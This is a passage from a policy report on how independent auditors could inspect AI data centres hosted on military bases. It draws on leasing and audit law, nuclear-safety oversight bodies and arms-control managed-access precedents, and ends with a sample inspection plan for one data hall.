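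These rules cover any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so they apply to a model trained at Fort Bliss and sold in Paris. The Commission could learn a good deal about that model without visiting the base, but it could not find out whether a second model was training in the next hall. European officials have no power to enter an American base.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The Act still covers a system that also has civilian uses. A developer therefore cannot exempt its commercial product by selling a copy to an army, although the army's copy is exempt. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, which leaves some room for dispute. I don't expect much to come of that, since the EU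 treaties leave national security to the member states.

These sources give an outside auditor no enforceable right to enter any of the four kinds of site. The sites differ in how much the auditor can obtain without that right.

| Site | Lease or contract | State audit law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site on base land | host may inspect; a new clause could admit auditors | developer owes an audit, commander can refuse entry | commercial model, if sold in the EU |
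| Shared site | as above for the tenant's hall; the military's share needs separate consent | developer's own work only | commercial model only |
| Commercial model on a classified network | government's audit rights as a customer | developer's general procedures; military use probably outside | public version only |
| State's own military AI site | no tenant, so no lease to amend | no power over a federal operator without Congress's consent | excluded if the use is purely military |

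### Groom Lake: inspectors entered, but their findings stayed secret

Congress has previously opened secret bases to hazardous waste inspections. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main American waste law, expressly applies to federal facilities and requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make yearly inspections of those that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. No AI law contains similar provisions.

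In 1994, former workers at Groom Lake, the Air Force site in Nevada known as Area 51, and the widows of two other workers sued defence officials and the EPA. They alleged that the Air Force had burned hazardous waste in open pits, that the fumes had made workers ill, and that the EPA had failed to inspect the site. The EPA inspected it while the case was under way, so the plaintiffs obtained part of what they wanted.

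They did not get the results. The trial judge held that the law required the EPA to publish its findings unless the president granted an exemption. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information about it to unauthorised people. The site still had to follow the other waste rules and allow inspections. Such an exemption lasts at most a year, but Clinton and his successors renewed it repeatedly.

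A court also dismissed the workers' case against the defence officials after the Air Force invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would harm national security. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the subject of the case was itself a state secret.

Groom Lake is good evidence that secrecy need not keep inspectors out, even at one of the most closely guarded sites in the country. It is weaker evidence that private auditors could get in, because the inspectors worked for another federal agency. Their entry also required a clear statute and a lawsuit. If an AI site were inspected under similar terms, a few cleared officials could learn that it was unsafe while the public, and perhaps the state that had asked for the audit, learned nothing.

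### A Mississippi lawsuit extends the security argument to private land

A lawsuit over xAI's data centres shows that the government may invoke national security even when a site is neither a military base nor classified. The complex spans the border between Southaven, Mississippi, and Memphis, Tennessee. The plaintiffs say it operates illegally and pollutes the surrounding area, and they are targeting the Mississippi power plant that supplies it. Terrill (2026) reported in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case.

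The department filed a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, with its motion. Stanley disclosed that American forces had used xAI's Grok model to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran. He also said that users of the military system in which Grok runs process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. He argued that if the plaintiffs shut the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, including the government's, and the Pentagon's work would suffer.

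At Groom Lake, the government was concerned about what outsiders might learn, while Stanley's concern was what the military might lose. The latter concern can arise at any commercial site whose models the military uses. It applies less directly to inspection, because an auditor can read logs and count chips without switching anything off. But if an audit law let a regulator halt training after a failed or incomplete audit, the Justice Department could make nearly the same argument against that law.

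### Clauses that would preserve access

Most of the leases are still unsigned, so access terms would be cheaper to add now than later. These would help most:

- **Named auditors.** The lease would admit listed outside auditors to the tenant's hall at fixed notice, once vetted, and require the commander to give written reasons for any refusal. The Army would be giving up discretion that the courts have let it keep, for up to 50 years. A right to postpone visits in an emergency would make this easier to accept, though commanders could overuse it.

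- **A duty on the tenant's customers.** Leaseholders such as Carlyle would have to put the same access terms into every contract with an AI developer. Without this, the lease would not bind the company whose work matters. The objection is commercial, because developers could rent chips at a site that asks less of them.

- **Separation.** The commercial hall would have its own entrance, power feed and network, outside the base fence where possible. This does more for a shared site than any promise of entry. It costs money, however, and gives up some of the protection that attracted the developer to the base.

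- **Model testing.** The lease would restore the testing memorandum from order 14141. Its weakness is independence, since one part of the government would be testing models on which another part relies. Adding a private or foreign evaluator would help, but the host would probably resist a foreign one.

- **Records kept elsewhere.** The operator would store a protected copy of its computing logs away from the base, so that an auditor could continue working if the commander closed the gate. Another copy gives thieves another target, and at a shared site the logs might reveal when the military was busy.

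- **A federal inspection statute.** Congress would consent to safety inspections on federal land and allow only written presidential exemptions lasting a year. This is the one measure on the list that could also cover the military's own AI sites. It needs a majority in Congress, and the repeated renewals at Groom Lake suggest that a one-year exemption can become permanent in practice.

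## Getting cleared outsiders in and keeping them independent

A lease clause or a statute can get an auditor onto a base, but the auditor also needs a security clearance to read classified information there. The agency that grants the clearance may be the one being inspected.

### How an outsider gets into a classified building

An applicant for an American security clearance needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a company that already works on classified contracts. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, called L and Q, which correspond roughly to Secret and Top Secret. Clearances go to American citizens, with narrow exceptions, so an international inspector would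 usually have to work without one.

The need-to-know requirement is a bigger obstacle for a private auditor. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, the executive branch must determine that a person requires particular information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An audit that Illinois requires a company to buy may not qualify. A contract with a federal agency would solve the problem, but the auditor would then work for part of the government that hosts the site.

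An audit firm also needs a *facility clearance*, which is approval of the company itself. Officials vet the firm's senior managers and check for foreign owners, lenders and directors. The times below are approximate, and a difficult case can take much longer.

| Step | Who decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's pass for a base | base commander | minutes to days |
| Facility clearance for the audit firm | usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | several months |
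| Secret clearance | the sponsoring department or its security agency | four to five months |
| Top Secret clearance | the same | about eight months |
| Entry to a special-access programme, open only to people on its own list | the programme's managers | no fixed limit |
| Visit to a classified area | the site's security office | days to weeks |
| Approval of measuring equipment | the official responsible for the network's security | weeks to months |

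Some of these steps can happen at the same time, but a new team should still expect to wait most of a year before it sees a Top Secret system. Unannounced visits are therefore possible only if a pool of inspectors already holds clearances.

Classified buildings admit uncleared people, such as repair workers. Staff switch off screens and cover papers, and an escort stays with the visitor. An auditor could count racks under these conditions but couldn't read logs. Visitors leave phones, laptops and smart watches outside, and a drive that has been connected to a classified network normally never leaves. Inspectors may therefore have to leave their instruments at the site or borrow the host's, which they would have to trust.

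An applicant who is denied a clearance has few ways to challenge the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside appeals board could not review the merits of a clearance denial. The Energy Department hears disputes over its own clearances. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Summary of Decisions* (2026) records one such case decided against the applicant in late July and another decided in the applicant's favor.

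Congress has set a timetable for clearing one group of outsiders, the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, which reviews how the government estimates the radiation doses of former weapons workers. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*, the Energy Secretary should decide on a clearance within 180 days of a complete application and must tell Congress how many applications the department granted and denied. The word "should" weakens the deadline, but reporting the counts to Congress would expose an agency that was quietly turning inspectors down.

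### Resident inspectors at American weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the longest-running American example of outside safety oversight of secret sites. The Energy Department both runs and regulates the plants that make nuclear weapons. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) traces the Board's creation in 1988 to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public.

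The Board covers ten active sites, listed in *Nuclear Safety* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The department has offered land for data centres at three of them, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho. The Board could not inspect a data centre there, because its authority covers only nuclear facilities used for defence.

The Board keeps resident inspectors at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Y-12 at Oak Ridge. They are the Board's own employees, with clearances and offices on site. They walk through the plants, attend meetings and write regular public reports. The Board also reviews the design of new defence nuclear facilities before construction begins.

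It cannot fine anyone or stop work. Its main tool is a formal recommendation, and the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* sets out how one proceeds:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final text, leaving out anything classified.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, extendable to 90, to accept or reject it in public.
4. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises it, and the Secretary makes a final decision within 30 days and explains it to Congress.
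5. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

A warning of an imminent or severe threat goes to the president instead. The arrangement relies on embarrassment and sometimes fails. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plants at Savannah River, where the Board feared that a fire after an earthquake could endanger nearby workers. The Board then demanded yearly progress reports, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

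### The 2018 order and the law that answered it

For two decades, the department and the Board dealt with each other under a manual they had first developed together. In May 2018 the department replaced it with Order 140.1. Dan Brouillette, then Deputy Secretary, told a hearing that the manual was outdated and had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers.

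The order narrowed the Board's subject, "public health and safety", to the safety of people beyond the site boundary, as the Project On Government Oversight objected in a public comment (POGO, 2018). This excluded workers such as technicians handling plutonium. The order also limited the Board's dealings with the contractors who run the plants, according to Defense Daily. By April 2019 the department had twice in a row shut Board staff out of certain meetings at a site that a Board member declined to name (Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

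Congress responded in December 2019, 19 months after the order. It changed the Board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department gives a facility. It also added the safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission. The Secretary may now withhold information from a person only if they lack a clearance or don't need the information for their duties. Refusals of written requests must be in writing, and the Board and the department must both report refusals to Congress twice a year. The department issued a new order in June 2020.

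GAO later found that some restrictions in the 2018 order had no basis even in the old statute. It also reported that Board officials worried the department could use the new ground for denying access, which concerns a person's duties, to withhold information the Board had always received. The department and the Board signed a memorandum of understanding in 2022 to prevent that.

### One member left, and a second fight over scope

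The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Joyce Connery retired, and had not had all five members since before the COVID pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025)). Summers understood at the time that the White House was vetting two candidates, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*, but Lee was still the only member in July 2026.

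Congress had made the loss of a quorum more likely. The 2019 act that strengthened the Board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* points out. After a year without a quorum, the Board can essentially offer only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. The Secretary could always reject a formal recommendation but had to do so publicly, whereas informal advice can go unanswered.

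On 10 March 2026 Sosson and another senior official, James McConnell, sent field managers a memorandum about the Board. They told staff to refer to headquarters any request they thought might exceed the Board's authority, and to provide nothing in the meantime. They also ruled out sharing draft safety standards and stressed that the Board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or the safety of weapons themselves. DNFSB (2026) reproduced the memorandum in a letter of protest to the Energy Secretary.

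The effects showed within weeks. In its January report to Congress, the Board had described delays but no formal refusals. By 10 July it listed eight explicit refusals, plus nine staff requests so overdue that it counted them as refusals too. It called its access problems the worst in its history (DNFSB (2026)). At Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, the Board had been reviewing the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives, which could send current into a weapon if faulty. The department supported two meetings, then paused its cooperation on 11 March to consider whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, and four months later it had not given an answer.

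Inspectors can be allowed into a site and still be denied information about it. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) describes Board staff walking through facilities on 16 April and, the same day, meeting the local office's lawyer about the information they were no longer getting. The office had cut off their access to its databases and was blacking out parts of safety reports that it judged to concern non-nuclear work. The dispute was still unresolved on 23 November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on it.

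The Board has the stronger argument about access, although the department reasonably argues that an advisory board shouldn't direct its operations, and the statute does exclude weapons safety from the Board's remit. Congress gave the Board access to the information "the Board considers necessary", including information about weapons where its work requires it. The law also forbids the Board to publish deliberative material, a rule that would be pointless if the department could withhold all such material.

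A stronger legal argument has not restored access to the documents. The Board can issue subpoenas under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board*, but so far it has relied on letters and reports to Congress.

### Britain licenses its warhead factories

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public corporation independent of the Ministry of Defence, licenses and inspects the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where AWE builds and maintains Britain's nuclear weapons. AWE must meet the same standard licence conditions as a civil nuclear power station. ONR can require improvements, withhold permission for an activity and prosecute.

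Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves warhead design to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, a body inside the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry also oversees site security. ONR can therefore judge whether a building is fit for handling a warhead without having to approve the warhead. AI inspection could be divided similarly, with outsiders checking the data hall and the model while a military body checks how the model directs weapons.

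ONR prosecuted AWE after an electrical arc nearly injured a worker at Aldermaston in June 2017, and a court fined the company £1 million in November 2018. This shows that a regulator can take a weapons site to court without exposing its secrets, although this case was easier because evidence about an electrical accident has little to do with warheads. A private consortium ran AWE at the time, but the ministry has owned the company since 2021, so a fine today would mostly move money from one part of government to another.

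### Auditors inside the intelligence agencies

An *inspector general* is a watchdog who works inside an agency but also reports to Congress. This position can give extensive access. In 2003 and 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, investigated the agency's secret detention and interrogation programme. His staff interviewed more than 100 people and watched videotapes of interrogations, and he reported that some interrogators had exceeded what the agency had authorised. In 2007 the CIA's director ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's own office.

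The defence secretary and the CIA director can each block such an investigation by their inspector general on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Department of Energy* lets the Energy Secretary deny the department's inspector general access to nuclear weapons data and intelligence. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including those at Defense and Energy.

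The Department of Energy had only an acting inspector general in November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking her to examine the department's revision of 46 operating directives and cancellation of four more. The letter raised the concern that the changes would end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. If a site stops keeping such records, an inspector will learn little even with full access to its files.

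GAO is more independent because it belongs to Congress, but it has had more trouble gaining access. The CIA has resisted its audits since the 1960s, and the Justice Department backed that position in 1988. A 2011 directive required intelligence agencies to presume they should cooperate but allowed them to withhold information about sources, methods and covert action. For special-access programmes, GAO's auditors need both the right clearance and a place on each programme's access list.

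Giving inspectors office space at a site doesn't ensure that they will inspect it. David Walker, then the head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in 2008 that his office still had space at the National Security Agency but didn't use it, because Congress had stopped asking for audits there.

### Naval reactors and the case for internal oversight

The US Navy's reactors have no outside safety regulator. One organisation, Naval Reactors, designs them, supervises their construction, trains their crews and judges their safety, and the Board's statute excludes these reactors. Their record is the best argument against requiring outside inspectors. The Navy has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation and reports no reactor accident.

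Supporters credit the concentration of responsibility. The director, normally an admiral, serves for eight years, far longer than most military commanders, and cannot blame another agency for a bad decision. The organisation keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and they report directly to headquarters. Its engineers know the equipment better than a visiting inspector would, and few outsiders need to see submarine secrets. The crews also have an interest in safety because they live close to the reactor.

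Internal oversight can catch misconduct too. In 2014 a sailor reported cheating on qualification exams at a training site in South Carolina, and the Navy removed at least 34 people from the programme, although the cheating had already gone on for years. The organisation is also somewhat more open than its legal position suggests, since it has sent new reactor designs to the civilian nuclear regulator for advice.

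AI sites lack most of the conditions that make the Naval Reactors approach work. Naval Reactors spent decades improving a few reactor designs under one chain of command, whereas competing AI developers release new models every few months. A submarine crew is also the first to suffer if its reactor fails, but a stolen or misbehaving model may harm people far from the data centre. The Navy's example does support permanent inspectors and long terms of office, which an outside body can also have.

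### What kept inspectors in and what pushed them out

The eight refusals the Board reported in July were about scope. Officials described the information as internal, preliminary or outside the Board's mission, and no refusal rested on a missing clearance. An AI law should therefore name the buildings, systems and records it covers and let the inspector decide what is relevant. Otherwise a host could label a training cluster "research infrastructure" and refuse to let the inspector in. Hosts will object that an inspector with that power could intrude on military operations. A quick ruling by a cleared judge would partly answer this objection.

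Clearances still threaten the Board's independence because the Energy Secretary grants them to its staff. A safer arrangement would give the decision, with a firm deadline, to an agency that neither owns the site nor uses its computers. Britain's vetting service has been part of the Cabinet Office, rather than the Ministry of Defence, since 2020.

Stationing inspectors permanently on site seems to help, though the evidence is weak. Problems are hard to hide from someone who is there every day. Four of the eight refusals concerned the Nevada site, where the Board has no resident inspector, and a fifth began with a request to attend a meeting about that site. But Nevada also hosts a lot of work outside the Board's remit, and two of the other refusals concerned Pantex and Y-12, which do have resident inspectors.

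The Board's engineers kept inspecting when the Board was down to one member, because it had delegated some functions to them. They also had their own budget. In 2020 the Board asked Congress for $28.8 million and 114 staff (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2020), or about $2.9 million and 11 people for each of its ten sites.

Vacancies harmed the Board beyond the loss of the missing members' work. Some Energy Department officials told the Board that they hadn't answered its requests because it lacked a quorum, though the law makes no such exception. A president who dislikes an inspectorate can weaken it by not nominating anyone. Letting members serve until their successors arrive would prevent this, but some would stay too long.

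### Who could do this for AI now

No existing body combines the legal authority, clearances and technical skill. The Board has cleared engineers but no mandate for AI. Inspectors general and GAO have mandates over federal agencies, but they usually audit programmes and would have to hire people who can examine training logs. The Commerce Department's AI testing institute has more relevant skills but belongs to the same executive branch as the military. The nuclear weapons laboratories have cleared computing experts, but they would in effect be inspecting their own department.

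Private AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but would need a sponsor and a facility clearance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. An AI evaluator might work with a non-profit defence research centre such as MITRE or RAND, where many staff have clearances. This is probably the fastest way to assemble a team, but the team would then depend on an organisation funded largely by government contracts.

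The safeguards Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce such conflicts but not remove them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. At a military site, these rules would also have to cover the host, since an auditor hoping for the next defence contract has a reason to be lenient with the Army.

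Nobody appears to have published a count of AI evaluators who hold clearances. As a rough guide to the need, the Board's ratio of 11 people per site, including headquarters staff, would mean about 90 people for eight AI sites with classified halls. A smaller team might be enough because a data centre has fewer lethal hazards than a plutonium plant, but AI companies are also trying to hire the people it would need.

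## Agreeing what inspectors may see and what stays covered

Even inspectors with security clearances must agree with the host on what they may look at in a data hall. *Managed access* is a set of agreed rules that lets inspectors check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have used such rules for decades, including at military sites.

### From the claim to the covers

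The parties first settle which claim the inspectors will check, because that determines what the inspectors need to see. Inspectors counting the chips in a hall, for example, have no reason to read a screen. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this principle to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one state demands because it suspects another of a violation. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows inspectors to use only the methods they need to settle the suspicion. They must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

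The host then briefs the inspectors, using a scale map that shows every structure. It may point out equipment, papers and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors write a plan naming the places they want to enter, and the host can propose changes.

The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It also chooses the entry and exit points and negotiates access to each place inside. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

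A host that doesn't want inspectors in every building can ask them to pick a set number or percentage to enter, and can do the same for the contents of a sensitive building. The inspectors choose, so the host cannot steer them away from a particular room. The host may also limit chemical tests to checking whether banned chemicals are present, which keeps the factory's other products secret.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may withhold access to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. Inspectors cannot overrule the host on the spot, so if it keeps refusing, they may be able to report only that it refused.

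Some of these rules would fail at an AI site, where inspectors come to check the computers that a chemical inspector can ignore. A host could log off all the computers and hide a training run without breaking the chemical rules.

The rules on exits have a similar gap. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, and the inspectors can later search some of them. People and private cars are exempt. This exemption makes sense for tanks of nerve agent but not for model weights, which someone can carry out in a pocket or send out through a cable.

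### Short notice and military secrets

The chemical rules can allow five days between notice and the inspectors' entry at a site the host has never declared. Nuclear inspectors can enter sooner under the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text that states adopt to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access. It requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a site where inspectors are already working (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

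Advance notice matters more for checking some claims than others. An operator would struggle to remove a hundred racks unseen in a day, since a loaded rack can weigh more than a tonne. But it could stop a training job and delete the files within minutes, so even two hours' notice might be too much for a check on what the chips were doing.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows managed access to keep weapons know-how from spreading, to meet safety and physical security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA must still be able to get credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity. A state can name in its declarations the places where it may want managed access. AI hosts should also name such places in advance, because declaring a room secret only when inspectors arrive invites suspicion.

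The list of reasons for limiting access does not include military secrecy. The United States, which already has nuclear weapons and accepted the protocol voluntarily, added an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. American law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes inspectors' access subject to the government's rights to limit it. The United States would probably ask for a similar exclusion in an AI agreement. If that exclusion covered all of a shared site, the commercial part would be exempt from inspection too.

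### How New START inspectors counted covered warheads

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. Each country could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* reports that by October of the second year the Americans had made 14 inspections and the Russians 12.

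Inspectors had to count a missile's reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, without learning their design. NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure, which ran roughly as follows when the host prepared the missile's front section in a closed room:

1. Once the inspectors reached the launcher they had chosen, the host could not remove any reentry vehicles from the missile.
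2. The inspectors checked that the room held no other reentry vehicles, then watched or sealed its exits.
3. Out of their sight, the host's staff put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle. The inspectors had the right to see the covers beforehand.
4. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away.
5. The inspectors searched the room again, in case someone had taken a reentry vehicle off and set it aside.

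If the host said that another object on the missile was not nuclear, it could prove this with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons. The two sides measured the natural background, B, then calculated a limit of B + 4√B. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Random variation in such counts is about √B, so an ordinary object would rarely exceed the limit by chance. An object at or below the limit passed as non-nuclear, and the inspectors learned nothing about the warheads beside it. A higher reading went into the report but did not prove that the object was a weapon. The test is less able to detect a bomb made only with uranium, which emits few neutrons.

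The treaty also let a host impound any equipment that it thought could do more than the inspection required. The rules were so detailed that they allowed inspectors "two rolls of adhesive tape", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes. The host's escort took any photographs with the host's camera, after the inspectors had agreed what each one would show.

Inspectors had to use the host's satellite receivers to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. They tested each receiver at two known locations, one chosen by each side, and sealed it in a case until they reached the silo. The same procedure would suit a classified data hall that bans outside electronics. Inspectors could test the host's cable tester on cables whose routes they already knew, seal it, and unseal it only in the hall.

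These procedures could not keep the inspections going when relations broke down. The two countries stopped visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022, according to NTI. President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*). The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that a formal notice a week later covered data exchanges as well as inspections.

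The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, and that President Trump apparently did not reply before the deadline. It also quotes an assessment that the limit on deployed warheads may have been exceeded by a small number during parts of 2024. The treaty's inspections were meant to settle doubts about excesses that small.

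### Resende: checking a plant without seeing its machines

In 2004 the IAEA wanted its inspectors to have a full view of the centrifuges at Brazil's new uranium enrichment plant in Resende, but Brazil refused. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Brazil had put panels around the machines and argued that their design, which its navy had developed, was a valuable secret.

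They reached a compromise late that year. The inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but the centrifuges themselves stayed covered. The plant opened in 2006.

The compromise worked because inspectors can check an enrichment plant by weighing the uranium that goes in and comes out and measuring how enriched it is. If the amounts balance and no unexplained pipe leaves the covered area, the operator has little opportunity to divert material. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement already allowed for this by letting a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step.

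At the end of 2025, Brazil was still not on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' list of states with an Additional Protocol. Without one, the IAEA can account for the uranium at Resende but has less power to look for an undeclared plant elsewhere, which leaves a bigger gap than the panels do.

### Parchin: the host takes the samples

The IAEA suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon inside a large steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had visited other parts of the complex in 2005, but when the IAEA asked in early 2012 to see the suspect building, Iran refused. Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, moving soil and laying asphalt around it.

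The two sides settled on managed access in 2015. That May, Iran's negotiator Abbas Araqchi said that access to non-nuclear sites would be limited to "environmental sampling", according to Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA to Access Non-Nuclear Sites within Framework of Additional Protocol* (2015). But at a location the IAEA picks itself, the model protocol also lets inspectors look around and use radiation detectors if the samples don't resolve the question.

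In September 2015 Iranian staff wiped surfaces in the building to collect samples while the IAEA monitored them, including by camera. Critics objected that Iran, the country under investigation, was collecting the evidence. The IAEA replied that its procedures had ensured the samples were authentic. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, also walked through the building and found it empty and recently renovated.

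Laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals. It added that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. The IAEA's board closed the wider inquiry that December without settling the matter.

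The delay of more than three years probably did more damage than letting Iranians take the swipe samples. Inspectors at AI sites could face a similar arrangement if a host's engineer types the commands while they watch. This can work if the inspectors choose the commands and see the complete output, but it cannot recover logs that the operator deleted before the inspectors arrived.

### Measuring a secret and showing only the answer

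The 1987 INF Treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron emissions differed. Inspectors could hold a detector near a closed missile canister and confirm that it contained the permitted type.

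The treaty also put inspectors at factory gates. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that about thirty Americans lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck leave. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither team needed to see the whole production line, because a banned missile would have had to leave through the gate.

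Sometimes the measurement itself is secret. For example, the gamma rays from a warhead can reveal what it contains and how it is built. An *information barrier* is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only a limited result, such as yes or no.

Britain and Norway began working on one in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help such a country make them. British officials therefore could not simply show Norwegian inspectors a warhead and trust them to keep what they saw secret.

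In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the owners of a nuclear bomb and Britons playing inspectors from a state without one. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. The inspectors followed it through a mock dismantlement, using seals and cameras to make sure nobody replaced it. The information barrier measured its gamma rays and showed the inspectors only a pass or fail. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access to the buildings. Later versions of the barrier were meant to detect plutonium and check whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons.

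The host feared that the device might store or transmit the full measurement, while the inspectors feared that someone had rigged it to show a pass on a hidden signal. Neither side could rely on a device that the other had built alone. The host also would not let inspectors take the device home afterwards, because its memory might hold secrets.

The two countries therefore designed it together from fairly simple parts. Their solution was to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose among them at random. One copy goes to the warhead and stays with the host, while the inspectors take another away and dismantle it to look for tampering. A host that rigged some of the copies would risk being caught, but a flaw that both sides missed would be in every copy.

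Even a genuine pass shows only that the container holds material with the agreed properties, not that the material is part of a real warhead. A host could present a lump of plutonium and keep the weapon. So inspectors also need to know where the object came from, for example by watching it being taken off a missile.

### A managed-access plan for one data hall

Suppose a hall on an Army base has 120 racks with 72 accelerators each. A developer uses 100 racks, or 7,200 accelerators, and the Army uses 20. The developer claims that it has no other accelerators in the hall and that no data cable connects its racks to the Army's.

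The operator first gives the inspectors a confidential inventory. Krawec suggests such a list should cover networking, storage and cooling equipment as well as chips. The host marks the sensitive areas on a floor plan, and both sides agree on the covers and instruments before anyone sets an inspection date.

| Part of the hall | What inspectors can see | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial racks | every rack and its position | labels that name customers |
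| Military racks | 20 numbered enclosures and the floor around them | the equipment inside |
| Screens | nothing | all displays, which the host blanks while jobs keep running |
| Customer records | a permanent code number for each customer | names and contracts |
| Model code and weights | nothing | all files |
| Data cables | every cable that enters or leaves the commercial rows | where military cables go after leaving the hall |
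| Power feeds | the route and maximum capacity of each feed | live readings for the military racks |
| Chip identities | serial numbers in racks that the inspectors choose | everything else in the opened servers |

The inspectors walk an agreed route and count every rack. They pick 20 of the 100 commercial racks at random, and the host's technicians open them. If ten racks did not match the inventory, the inspectors would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If five did not match, the chance would be about 68%. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a mismatch once the rack is open.

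Next the inspectors trace the cables. If the host refuses to open a network cabinet because it serves the Army, the host has to offer another check. It could unplug every link between that cabinet and the commercial rows while the inspectors watch, then let them seal the empty sockets. At the next visit, the seals would show whether anyone had reconnected the racks.

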